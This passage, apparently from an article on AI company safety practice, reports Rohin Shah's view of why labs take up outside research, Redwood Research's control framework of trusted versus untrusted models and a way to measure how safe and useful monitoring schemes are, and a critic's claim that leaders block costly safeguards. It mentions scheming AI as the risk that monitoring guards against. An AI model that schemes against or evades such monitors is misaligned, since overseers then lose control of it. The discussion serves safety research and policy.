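This limit also affects which outside research a company takes up. Shah advises outsiders to think of the companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He says DeepMind does care, since it paid for an AGI safety team when it didn't have to, but everyone there is busy. He recommends that outsiders explain exactly what the company needs to do and why it won't interfere with the model's other requirements.

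He has found Redwood Research's work on control more useful than any other outside work. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models. Redwood contributed a distinction between trusted models, which are usually too weak to scheme effectively, and untrusted ones, along with a way to measure how safe and useful different monitoring schemes are. A company can apply these ideas to monitors it already planned to build. Researchers working on the theory of goal-directed agents don't yet have anything a company can apply like this. Companies may therefore neglect slow research even if nobody there has decided it matters less.

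An outside critic of DeepMind's plan thinks the safety team has good plans and does good work, but that the main obstacle is the company's leaders, who won't approve even moderately costly measures. The critic thinks the same is true of Anthropic.

The two explanations overlap, because leaders help decide how many safety changes the engineers can fit in. They could make room for more by accepting a launch two weeks later, or a model slightly worse at something else. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to give the safety team more engineers. If more safeguards then went into use, capacity had been the problem, but not if the engineers built more and the leaders still approved only three.

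Anthropic's leaders have since delayed their next pretraining run, which is more than a moderate sacrifice. Most of the extra safety work is likely to go into measures the company can finish before that run starts, so the delay helps its ability to make quick changes more than it helps research that takes years.
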